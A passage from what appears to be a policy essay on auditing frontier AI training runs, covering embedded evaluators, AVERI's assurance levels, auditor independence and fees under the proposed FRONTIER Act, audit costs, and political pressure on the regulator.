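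Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that would act earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. The proposal would let the government block risky training. To use this power, a regulator would have to learn what the developer intended to do before the run began, and the developer's description could become the approved plan. The regulator would still need a duty to compare the completed run with that plan, and enough staff to do so.

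### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, usually with an account on its internal systems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators, with access like an employee's, and has begun working with them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them at every company.

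The main advantage of having an evaluator watch the run is timing, because the evaluator can see a job start, ask the engineer what it is for and save a hash of the log the same day. If the log showed a 26-minute crash, the evaluator could look for the repair ticket that night. The evaluator could also read random samples of what the scoring program received, as Redwood Research suggested, without any new law.

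But companies restrict employees' access to weights, unreleased projects and security systems, and an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's permissions might never learn that a second cluster existed. An agreement that promises only "employee-like" access is therefore too vague. It should list the systems the evaluator can open and require the company to give the evaluator a log of every request it refuses.

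The other weakness is that embedded evaluators depend on the company hosting them. The company controls their access to its buildings and accounts, and can end a voluntary arrangement. They may also need its approval to publish anything. An evaluator who hopes to come back next year, or to get a job there, has a reason to describe a serious deviation as a misunderstanding.

For decades, US bank regulators have had trouble keeping examiners independent when they are stationed at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. Beim found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed said they had seen "capture set in" within three weeks.

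Government evaluators, like those in the SAFE AI Act, would not need the company's permission to stay. The regulator could also have them send their reports to it and the company at the same time. It could move them to a different developer every year or two, though a new evaluator may need months to learn how a company's training system works.

### How much an audit proves

Two audits can both end with "we found no material deviation" even if one team read a slide presentation and the other re-ran hundreds of segments. To distinguish such audits, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). AAL-1 audits are limited in length and rely heavily on what the company provides, while AAL-4 is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

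For the example plan, an auditor working at the lowest level of assurance might read the developer's summary of the run, interview the heads of each stage and test the finished model. This could catch an honest mistake such as a missing dataset. At the highest level, the auditor would need records that the developer couldn't edit, such as power readings from the auditor's own meters and hashes submitted every day. The auditor would also replay random segments of the run on trusted machines. The network devices and guarantee processors that could make this easier don't exist yet as products, so the highest level of assurance isn't available for a frontier run today.

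An auditor could add numbers to the level. For example, the auditor could write, "We replayed 300 of 10,000 pretraining segments. If 1% had deviated, we would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. We did not test for deviations confined to a single segment." A reviewer can use that statement to decide whether to ask for more, which is harder with only "AAL-2".

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

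The developer chooses and pays the auditor for the yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The clause doesn't mention other services the auditor might sell to the same client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a critical report would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal.

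The bill is stricter for the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization" with a government licence. The organization would disclose where its money comes from, report to the regulator and the developer at the same time at least every six months, and describe any material limits on its access.

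A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a reason to report problems in writing, even though the developer is paying it.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill also requires the GAO, Congress's auditor, to report each year on whether the audit industry stays independent of AI companies. A simpler safeguard for the example plan would be to have the reviewer choose the verifier and the developer pay for it, so that a strict verifier would not lose its next contract by annoying the company it had checked.

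Independence is hard to keep in a field with so few people. *Trust but Verify* reports that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal, and most people who understand training well enough to audit it learned at a developer. A ban on hiring former developer employees as auditors would exclude much of the available talent, so a rule that stops auditors from auditing their recent employers seems more workable.

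Audit methods are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Some methods for checking a training run do exist, and an auditor can already compare hashes, add up chip-hours and trace documents. Methods for replaying a frontier-scale run and verifying its reinforcement learning are much less mature. If every frontier developer hires an auditor by December 31, many of the first audits will probably be near the bottom of AVERI's scale.

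### Secrets, cost and political pressure

To protect its secrets, a developer could restrict note-taking under the FRONTIER Act, forbid copying and make the auditor read records on its premises.

These limits could also protect a dishonest developer. If an auditor reads a log in March but may not copy it, nobody can prove in June that the company has replaced it. Letting the auditor take away a hash of the log would solve most of this problem, so the rules should explicitly exempt hashes from the ban on copying. Replay requires the weights themselves, so it would have to run on the small trusted cluster described earlier.

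The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act drew complaints about the burden on business. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. For the example plan, replaying 3% of pretraining would cost about $1 million in computing, and storing 10,000 checkpoints would cost about $500,000. Ten auditors working for six months might add $2 million, if each cost $400,000 a year. The total, about $3.5 million, would be roughly 7% of the cost of renting the cluster.

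Those costs would weigh more heavily on smaller developers. A developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in spending over three years would pay about 1% of its annual AI spending for this audit, compared with about 0.1% for one that had spent $10 billion. This is the basis for the charge that audits favour incumbents, which can spread a fixed cost over a larger business. The bill partly addresses this by exempting small companies and imposing the stricter system only on the largest, but a company just above the lower threshold would still carry the heaviest burden for its size.

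Large companies can also influence the rules directly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and *Politico* published in October. Hashim thinks the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Amodei's principles, published the following month, included auditing and embedded evaluators. A useful test of any such proposal is whether it gives outsiders access to training records, because a company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have little reason to open its job logs to someone it had not chosen.

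Political pressure could also affect the government's side. Under the July bill, an under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license verifiers and write the audit rules. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, the president appoints every other under secretary in the department and the Senate confirms them. The essay attributes the difference to a quirk of naming, since an earlier draft gave much of the same work to the director of CAISI, whom the Commerce Secretary also appoints.

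A Commerce Secretary who wanted to help one developer or punish another could pressure the person who decides which verifiers keep their licences. The Secretary could also pressure evaluators who work for CAISI under the SAFE AI Act. A fixed term for the head of the office would help. So would requiring verifiers to file their reports with Congress as well as the department, because they could then put a deviation on record even if the department chose not to act.
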